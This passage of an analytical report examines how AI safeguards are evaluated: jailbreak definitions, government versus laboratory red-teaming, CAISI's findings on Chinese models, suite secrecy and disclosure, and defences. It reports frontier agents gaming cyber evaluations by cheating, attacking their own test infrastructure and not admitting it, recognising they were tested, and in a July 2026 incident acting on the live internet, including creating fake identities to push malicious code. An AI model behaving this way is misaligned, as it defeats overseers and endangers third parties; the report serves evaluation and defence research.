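Companies and outside testers also define universal jailbreaks differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 challenge required answers to all ten questions, while FAR.AI required 54 of 72. An attack with an independent 90% chance of working on each question would get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions in a single pass only 35% of the time, but it would almost certainly meet FAR.AI's threshold. A company using the stricter definition would therefore find fewer universal jailbreaks in an equally weak model.

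Red-teaming results also depend on when a company stops testing. Suppose two companies have identical safeguards, and an expert needs 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. If the first company stops after 200 hours, it has a 67% chance of finding nothing. If the second continues for 2,000 hours, that chance is about 2%, so the more diligent company will probably be the one that has a failure to report.

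Repairs also make red-team results harder to interpret. A red team may find twelve attacks, wait for the engineers to block them, and run the same twelve again. If none succeeds, the repairs worked on those attacks, but an outsider could easily mistake the zero success rate for an estimate of how the model would fare against new ones. A useful system card would give the results before and after the repairs, and the hours spent looking for new attacks afterwards.

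### What each approach is good for

The table compares a fixed government suite with a laboratory's own red-teaming, in the form each usually takes.

| | Standard government suite | Laboratory red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To compare models or follow one over time | To find weaknesses and repair them before or after launch |
| Attacker assumptions | The same profile and budget for every model | Set by each company, often for one product |
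| Repeatability | High, if the tester records the settings | Low for manual work, higher for automated attacks |
| Novelty of findings | Low, since the attacks already exist | High, if testers have time to explore |
| Comparability | Good between models tested under the same conditions | Poor between companies |
| Independence | The tester doesn't profit from sales, but may face political pressure | The company selects the tests and benefits from a good result |
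| Speed of repair | Slow, because the tester has to report the weakness to the company | Fast, because the testers can talk to the engineers the same day |

The best argument for laboratory red-teaming is that it makes products safer. If a team finds a jailbreak and engineers block it within days, users benefit even if nobody can compare the result with another company's. Ranking models with a standard suite, however accurately, does not fix their vulnerabilities. The company also has the model's weights, its safeguards' internal scores and its records of real misuse, and does not have to negotiate for access to them.

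A standard suite is more valuable to someone who has to choose between models or who doubts a developer's claims. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published results that put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's (2026) tests, the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Those tests measured capability, but a developer can also choose flattering tests of its safeguards. If a company publishes no safety results, an outsider's test may be the only evidence the public gets.

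In practice, the two columns of the table overlap considerably. The joint work of 2025 was exploratory government red-teaming, with weekly meetings and fixes between attacks. CAISI's suites also contain more than fixed attacks. Its private hijacking test, HijackEval, pairs public attacks with an automated system that searches for new ones suited to each model (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The system proposes one candidate attack at a time, and CAISI plots the success rate of the best attack so far. Five independent runs show how much the result varies by chance. By this measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

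Laboratories report standard benchmark results in almost every system card, and they do not necessarily use their freedom to look for unexpected risks. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on a few categories chosen in advance, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. A laboratory red team that spends all its time on those categories may explore less than a government team that is free to choose what it tests.

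### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models are the closest thing to a public series of government safeguard results. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate such models and publish the results. It had released five reports by August 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department.

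| Model | Report published | Safeguard tests | Main safeguard finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak, and agent hijacking | Much weaker than the American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber and biology requests, public jailbreaks, and agent hijacking | Mixed |
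| Kimi K3, tested jointly with UK AISI | July 2026 | No separate test, but testers watched for refusals during hacking tasks | Did not prevent attempts at hacking |

The most quoted figures come from the first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It says that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

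Accounts of the full report give slightly different numbers. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, while Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The figures probably cover different models or sets of requests. Either way, the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is far too wide for sampling error to explain.

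It is less clear what the gap measures. Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without refusals, objected that CAISI had not included other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones, so the problem may not be specific to DeepSeek or to China. His argument has some merit. One of the four American models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss, does have open weights, and Hartford calls its larger version very easy to jailbreak. But NIST's summary gives a single figure of 8% for the American reference models, so readers can't tell how gpt-oss did.

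Hartford also complains that nobody outside CAISI can verify results from its private benchmarks, and that the report is industrial policy presented as science. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, made the second charge more plausible by introducing the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Within days, members of Congress were using it against Chinese AI, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but political pressure can affect which tests a government runs and when it publishes the results. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of the model's release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated.

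Hartford has an interest in the dispute because his models compete for the same users. He stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, but NIST's summary doesn't claim there were any. The security finding was instead that outsiders could manipulate the models, including copies running on a private computer.

### A more careful test, with mixed results

The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 addresses some of these objections because CAISI explains its method in more detail. For hacking, CAISI used 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It submitted them without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, chosen separately for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both ways. The best jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed, which CAISI measured by counting relevant keywords.

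GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits with software tools but had no openly malicious framing. If the suite had contained only the 30 requests, the model would have looked fairly well protected against cyber misuse, but a hacker who didn't mention criminal intent would have found that it wasn't.

Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks imitates an attacker who tries many, but it can exaggerate a model's weakness. If each jailbreak works on 10% of requests and the results are independent, the highest score among the 30 on a set of 30 requests would average about 22%. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI did so for its hijacking attacks but doesn't mention doing so for the cyber requests. GLM-5.2 complied with few of the cyber requests, so the bias can't have produced the main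 finding, but it could matter in a close comparison between two models.

The biology results were worse. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counted as dangerous.

CAISI also tested the two groups of models under different conditions. The American closed models had the filters that ordinary users face. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters, as a business or a hacker might. The comparison is fair for judging which product is easier to misuse in practice, but it can't show whether Chinese developers are worse at refusal training. Z.ai's own website may have filters that CAISI never tested, and CAISI warns that tests through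 the developers' own services could give different results.

The claim in Just Security that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak" therefore goes further than CAISI's evidence, at least for refusals of openly malicious cyber requests. The series of reports is too irregular to show a trend. Two of the five have no safeguard results, and the late-July *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. In those tests, Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, and all 32 in one attempt out of ten.

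The Kimi K3 report appeared a week after the model's release, which suggests that there was no technical reason for some earlier reports to be so slow. More frequent tests would still miss some problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and a suite of public jailbreaks is an ordinary evaluation in this sense. Finding something unusual in a particular model takes the open-ended testing that laboratories do on their own products, and the Chinese laboratories have published little of it.

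### When several governments run the same test

If one agency's results depend on its settings, results from several agencies will differ even more. To find out how much, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) have run joint exercises in which several national teams work on the same tests.

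The pilot tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, detailed records allowed members to compare their methods and discuss the effects of the differences. The first lesson in the write-up was that small differences in method "can have a large impact" on results. Network staff and members had to debug the code together before they could interpret the numbers.

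Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise's aim as a shared way of testing across many languages. An English-only suite can miss that a safeguard fails in other languages.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents instead of conversation. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran its cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the tests of safety across languages, agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases in English. This was only marginally better than in other languages overall, and for some models and risks English was worse. The best result in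 any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational exercise. UK AISI and its partners treat that fall as only a hint that agents are harder to make safe, because the models, topics and amounts of data had also changed.

CAISI's reports include examples of the small differences that matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommends. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on a well-known software benchmark, probably because it uses different instructions, different software around the model and a different limit on how much text the model may process. CAISI also had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to run, and picked a compressed one because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users.

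The same agency can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In early July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24%. The published reports include no explanation for the change. A gap of under three points hardly affects the verdict on GLM-5.2, but under a safety rule with a 23% limit, the model would have passed in one report and failed in the other.

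CAISI guards against faulty settings by first reproducing some of the developer's published scores. If it gets the same score as Z.ai on a standard science test, its copy of the model is probably running correctly. It couldn't do this for safeguards, because Z.ai had published no safeguard results. The network could instead provide a small reference set of harmless stand-in requests and attacks with known results on an older model. A team that didn't get the known results would know to check its prompts, filters and graders before testing anything new.

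Safeguard tests have one more source of disagreement than capability tests because someone has to judge whether an ambiguous answer was harmful. The third exercise used language models as judges and examined how good they were. A judge that reads English better than Swahili could make a model look safer in one of those languages even if the model behaved identically in both.

### Turning discoveries into test items

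Open-ended red-teaming is the best source of attacks for a standard suite. Usually, people explore freely, somebody sorts the attacks that succeeded, and a few of those become tests that anyone can repeat.

The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark came from a public competition that Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025 with AISI's support. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios, trying to make them break the rules of their job, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Zou and colleagues selected a set of the strongest attacks as the benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all of the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

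Sorting the attacks is the laborious part. A competition rewards an attack for working once, and with 1.8 million attempts, many will work once by luck. A curator can rerun each apparent success ten times and keep those that work at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 2% would pass that check less than once in a million tries, whereas one with a rate of 70% would pass about 95% of the time. The curator then has to remove near-duplicates, check that the agent actually took the forbidden action, and test whether the attack works on other models.

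The last check is whether the attack works on many models or only one. An attack that works on many can go into a common suite. If it works on only one, the company should be told so it can fix the weakness, and it might keep the attack as a regression test, which engineers rerun after each update to check that the weakness hasn't returned. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent could serve only as a regression test. A curator can still take a general idea from such an attack, such as combining an ordinary software flaw with a hijacked model, and have testers build a new version for each product.

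The ART benchmark is a good example of a standard test that companies have adopted in their own reports. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, about one attack in twenty worked on the first attempt, a third worked within ten attempts and over 60% worked within a hundred. Those results were much better than those of rival models at the time.

A benchmark made from past successes, however, is biased toward the weaknesses that people found in the models of early 2025 with the tools they had then. A later model can resist every attack in the set and still have a new weakness that no participant could have looked for. Each new suite therefore needs another round of free exploration, and the laboratories and governments that do it have to be willing to share what they find.

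### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires both kinds of testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act gives little guidance on how to combine the two.

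Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply the AI Office with a safety framework that meets its criteria. The code asks for planned evaluations, such as red-teaming, and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as realistic misusers would. Signatories must also consider whether attackers could get around their safeguards. They must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

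The code does not prescribe a common set of attacks, a number of attempts or a pass mark. Two companies could comply with tests as different as those described above, and the AI Office would still have to work out which model was harder to misuse. A fixed list of attacks in a legal document would soon be obsolete, but the Office could ask every company for the same few facts without prescribing the attacks. These could include the hours spent, the version tested, the number of attempts per request and the reason for stopping.

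California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fines encourage companies to keep their commitments but also to make them vague, because a commitment to 5,000 hours of red-teaming is much easier to break than a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

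The United States has no binding federal testing standard. An article in Just Security proposes that NIST write a standard with American developers, covering jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and ideological bias. NIST can't enforce its guidelines, but they sometimes become binding in other ways. For example, its rules for protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts. The article estimates that $60 million a year would allow CAISI to test models regularly.

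Under that proposal, a model that passed the standard "would be considered safe", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Today's tests can't support that label. AISI doesn't regard even its own, deeper tests as grounds for certifying a model. For an open-weight model, a pass would cover only the version tested, not retrained versions.

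## Keeping a suite current, confidential and safe to run

A standard set of attacks becomes less informative with use, even if the testers chose every item well. UK AISI spent thousands of hours building its first suites and wanted to rerun them on each more powerful generation of models. Scores from an old suite are easy to compare with last year's, but they may no longer show how hard the model is to misuse.

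### Why suites decay

Attack suites go out of date mainly because developers patch the attacks they know about. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The fix helps users, but it also lowers the attack success rate on any suite that contains the jailbreak, even if attackers can find a replacement in an afternoon.

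Test items also leak into training data. A suite posted online may end up in the text that companies collect for their next model, or a company may train on it deliberately. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*), meaning that they learn the particular questions instead of the general skill. Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability evaluation, while leaked attacks make it look safer than it is in a safeguard evaluation, which gives its developer little reason to look for the leak.

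Testing can itself leak the attack suite. When testers attack a model that runs on a company's servers, the company receives every request they send. It can promise not to keep the requests or train on them, but the testers can't easily check that it keeps that promise. They avoid this problem only with models they can run on their own machines.

Attackers' methods change too, sometimes within months, as Google's threat reports of 2026 showed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that protective measures vary in effectiveness over time and between applications. A good result for a chatbot in spring may therefore not hold for an agent built on the same model the following winter.

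Models also outgrow capability suites. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index on tests "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturate in months. A suite's settings can go out of date too. AISI found that raising the limit on how much compute an agent can use changes its measured ability and how fast the most capable models seem to improve. If testers keep the old limit, they can compare this year's model with last year's, but they may underestimate what an attacker with a current compute budget could do.

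### A stable core and a hidden part

One remedy is to divide the suite into a fixed core and a hidden part. The core stays the same for years so that testers can track a model's safeguards over time. The hidden part contains attacks and requests that the developer hasn't seen, and testers replace them regularly. CAISI's hijacking test has a similar structure, pairing public attacks with an automated search for new ones.

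Suppose a suite has 100 core attacks and 100 hidden ones, and testers try each attack once on three versions of a model: the original, a patched version and an improved version. The developer built the patched version by training the original to refuse the core attacks, and the improved version by making the original better at recognising harmful requests in general. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Success rate of core attacks | Success rate of hidden attacks | Average |
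|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Patched | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| Improved | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Judged by the average score, the patched version looks much safer than the original and slightly safer than the improved one. But a new jailbreak would succeed against the patched version as often as against the original, and only the improved version makes new attacks harder. Testers should therefore report the two parts separately and treat a large gap between them as a sign of patching.

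They need the original's scores to interpret that gap. If the hidden attacks had worked only 10% of the time on the original, they would simply have been weaker than the core attacks. The gap also has to be too large to be plausibly due to chance. With 100 independent attempts in each part, the patched version's gap of 26 points has a standard error of about five points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a gap of six points easily could be.

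Replacing the hidden part also makes results harder to compare over time, because the new attacks may be stronger or weaker than the old ones. Suppose the hidden attacks succeed 30% of the time in spring, and a new set succeeds 20% of the time against an updated model in autumn. To find out whether the model improved, testers can run both sets on an unchanging reference model, such as a saved copy of an open-weight model. If the spring set succeeds on the reference model 60% of the time and the autumn set 40%, the new attacks are about a third weaker, which is enough to explain the whole drop. This correction is rough, since an attack that is weak against one model can be strong against another.

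Testers can give used-up hidden items to the developer as regression tests. Adding these items to the core would change it and spoil the comparison with earlier years.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

The hidden part of a suite must stay secret to be useful, which conflicts with the usual scientific practice of letting others check a result. When AISI first described its approach in 2024, it said it would keep the details of its method confidential to prevent manipulation and publish selected results without sensitive information (Buckley, 2024, *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*).

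Secrecy prevents gaming, and it also keeps useful material away from the people the tests are meant to stop. A working jailbreak would help them, as would a precise list of the questions that a weapons project has to answer. Even the name of a model can be sensitive. When the New York Times watched AISI's experts extract instructions for making anthrax, it agreed to withhold the name of the system for safety reasons, as The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* notes.

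The case for publishing a suite is that outsiders can find mistakes in it. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, spotted the badly chosen requests in a jailbreak study only because they could read them. A government suite can have the same fault. If nobody outside the agency sees the items, the fault may go uncorrected for years and affect the results for every model the agency tests.

These arguments apply much more to the test items than to the results. Publishing that a model complied with 94% of malicious requests gives a developer nothing to train on. It may help criminals choose a model, which justifies delaying publication until the developer has had time to respond, but not withholding the result permanently.

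The US government has nevertheless restricted the results. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July before its public reports stopped. When a suite is hidden but its scores are published, outsiders can at least notice implausible scores, but if the scores are secret too, the public has to trust the agency completely.

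A tester can publish its method and overall results while keeping the items private. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the American centre and announced in October 2026, takes roughly this approach. Experts selected and reviewed its 600 questions, which have both peaceful and dangerous uses. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale says it has kept the data private so that models can't have seen it before. That was presumably true of the first round, but any company whose servers handled the questions has now received them.

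To be useful, such a summary should include the number of items, how people wrote and checked them, the number of attempts and the grader's error rates. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the suite before testing begins. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who later sees the items can use the hash to confirm that the tester didn't change them after seeing the results.

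Auditors could come from other governments. AISI might give a Japanese or Canadian team 50 randomly chosen items and ask it to rerun and grade them. If the two teams disagree on ten of the 50, the published score needs a wide margin of error. This catches ambiguous requests and faulty graders without putting anything online, but each additional team increases the risk of a leak. An audit by another government also wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts governments in general.

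Some testers publish results without naming the models. Raconteur mentions results for 22 anonymised models that AISI had tested. Anonymity makes companies more willing to cooperate, and anonymised results can still show that a problem is widespread. But they don't help a hospital choose between two products, and they spare a company the embarrassment that might have made it fix its product sooner.

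### Telling developers in stages

Software security has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, then publishes the details. On 2 September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which explores how far this practice suits AI safeguards.

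They started from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which recommends basic steps such as a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches someone who can act on it. Many AI companies lack even that. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36%, or about 95, offered no way to report a weakness. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for them, so he has a professional interest in better reporting.)

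AISI and the NCSC considered bounty programmes, which pay people for finding ways past safeguards, and disclosure programmes, which give them a place to report what they find. According to Professional Security, the advice draws on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan competition and evaluating safeguards itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles:

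- The company should define the programme's scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before opening the programme.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing an attack.

The two agencies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also left open which companies a tester should tell about a jailbreak and how to judge its severity. A software flaw often affects one product, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If a tester tells only one company, the others stay exposed, but telling all of them gives more people a chance to leak the attack. Severity is hard to judge without knowing where companies have deployed the model.

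Disclosure also makes a government suite less useful, because an attack stops measuring anything new once the developer knows about it. Keeping a dangerous jailbreak secret to get a better measurement would still be hard to defend, since users and potential victims would remain exposed. But testers can get one more measurement from a class of attacks by disclosing it in two batches.

Suppose testers find twenty attacks that exploit the same weakness, and each works on about 60% of requests. They give the developer ten, wait for the repair, and test all twenty again. If the disclosed attacks succeed 2% of the time and the others 55%, the developer has only blocked particular wordings. If the others have fallen to 10%, the developer has repaired most of the underlying weakness. The testers then hand over the remaining ten. The delay should last days rather than months, because working attacks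 remain unpatched in the meantime. An especially dangerous attack should go to the developer at once.

### When the model cheats

A suite that hasn't leaked can still give a false score if the model finds a way around the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, AISI reported cheating attempts in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

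In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. The model is only allowed to hack the target. AISI's researchers used another language model to read the record of each run and label the cheating. Some models searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer.

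The Decoder gives the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the monitoring model can miss cases. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the way a company trains its model matters more.

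A successful cheat usually raises the score. Suppose that in 100 runs a model solves 40 by the intended route, fails 48 without cheating, and cheats in 12, finding the flag in five of those. A grader that checks only for the flag would report a 45% success rate.

Correcting the score is difficult. If testers count all 12 cheating runs as failures, the score is 40%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. If they drop the 12 runs, the score is 40 out of 88, or 45%, almost the same as with the cheating included. Dropping them is fair only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set. It is safest to report a range, from 40% if the model would have failed all 12 tasks to 52% if it would have solved them all.

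Some kinds of cheating also matter more for misuse than others. Finding a published solution shows little about a model's ability to attack a real company, for which no solution exists. Breaking out of the target into a neighbouring system violates the rules of the test, but a criminal might find that ability useful. Testers should therefore record the type of cheating along with the count, since a run they exclude from the score may still show a dangerous ability.

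AISI found no easy way to detect cheating. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to check for cheating before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published score. This takes time, which is scarce before a launch. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent research organisation, and AISI warns that in the worst case it can invalidate results entirely.

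One of AISI's examples also showed a risk to the testers. They had mistakenly set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and set off a security alert.

### The incident of July 2026

A week after that post appeared, AISI discovered that its agents had been acting against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a cyber evaluation that compared an old simulated network with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking requests.

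Agents acted outside the task in ten runs, taking 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The nine runs were therefore not independent, so they can't give a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

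AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm, although it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI attributes their behaviour to several factors. The agents pursued a hard goal persistently, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, an omission that Out-Law also highlights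 in the 35-page technical report.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it announced that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes, with help from the NCSC:

- Testers now have tighter controls on internet access. AISI had said in August that staff would have to justify such access in each case instead of granting it by default.
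- Monitoring runs during the evaluation. The August plan was for a system that could flag or block an action outside the task as it happened.
- AISI has reconsidered the design of its tests and their environments. Its plan was to assume that a capable model might exceed its task, to limit in advance what it could do, and to check that each task was correctly specified and had a permitted solution.

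Other testers have made similar changes. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, then introduced a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person (CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*). On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they include a strict list of permitted network connections, single-use infrastructure where possible, and checks that every control works before agents restart. Single-use infrastructure would stop one run from affecting the next inside the test environment, but it wouldn't remove accounts an agent had created on outside websites.

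Testers also need to know which old results a fault affects. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular, which runs cyber evaluations for AI developers, traced incidents that several of its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. The commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a record of the configuration it used. Such records are even more important for a widely shared suite, because one faulty item can introduce a flaw into every agency's results at once.

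### What containment costs

AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Someone breaking into a company can download software, look up newly discovered flaws and rent a server. An agent that can reach only a short list of approved sites may fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could easily get, and the test would then understate how dangerous the model is.

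Testers can recover some of that realism by copying useful software and documentation into the closed environment, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need and may miss something an inventive agent would use. To estimate the effect of the restriction, they could run a weaker, well-understood model with and without internet access. If that model solves 30% of tasks with access and 24% without, the restriction matters, and the loss may be larger for a stronger model that makes better use of the internet.

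Real-time monitoring can also change the result. When a monitor ends a run early, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded, so the run shouldn't count as an ordinary failure. An overly sensitive monitor may stop legitimate hacking inside the simulated network, more often in tasks that require more hacking.

Checking that each task has a permitted solution removes one known cause of misbehaviour, but it also makes the tasks less realistic, because a real network may not have a permitted solution. AISI kept some of this realism in Zero Energy, where it did not plant a way in.

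Deception is harder to replace. A cyber test that forbids deception leaves out a common criminal method, but a test on the open internet may put real people at risk. Testers can instead simulate the people and websites. AISI published such a test in September 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A simulation is informative only if the agent behaves in it as it would elsewhere. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its closed environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite countermeasures. Even after the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.
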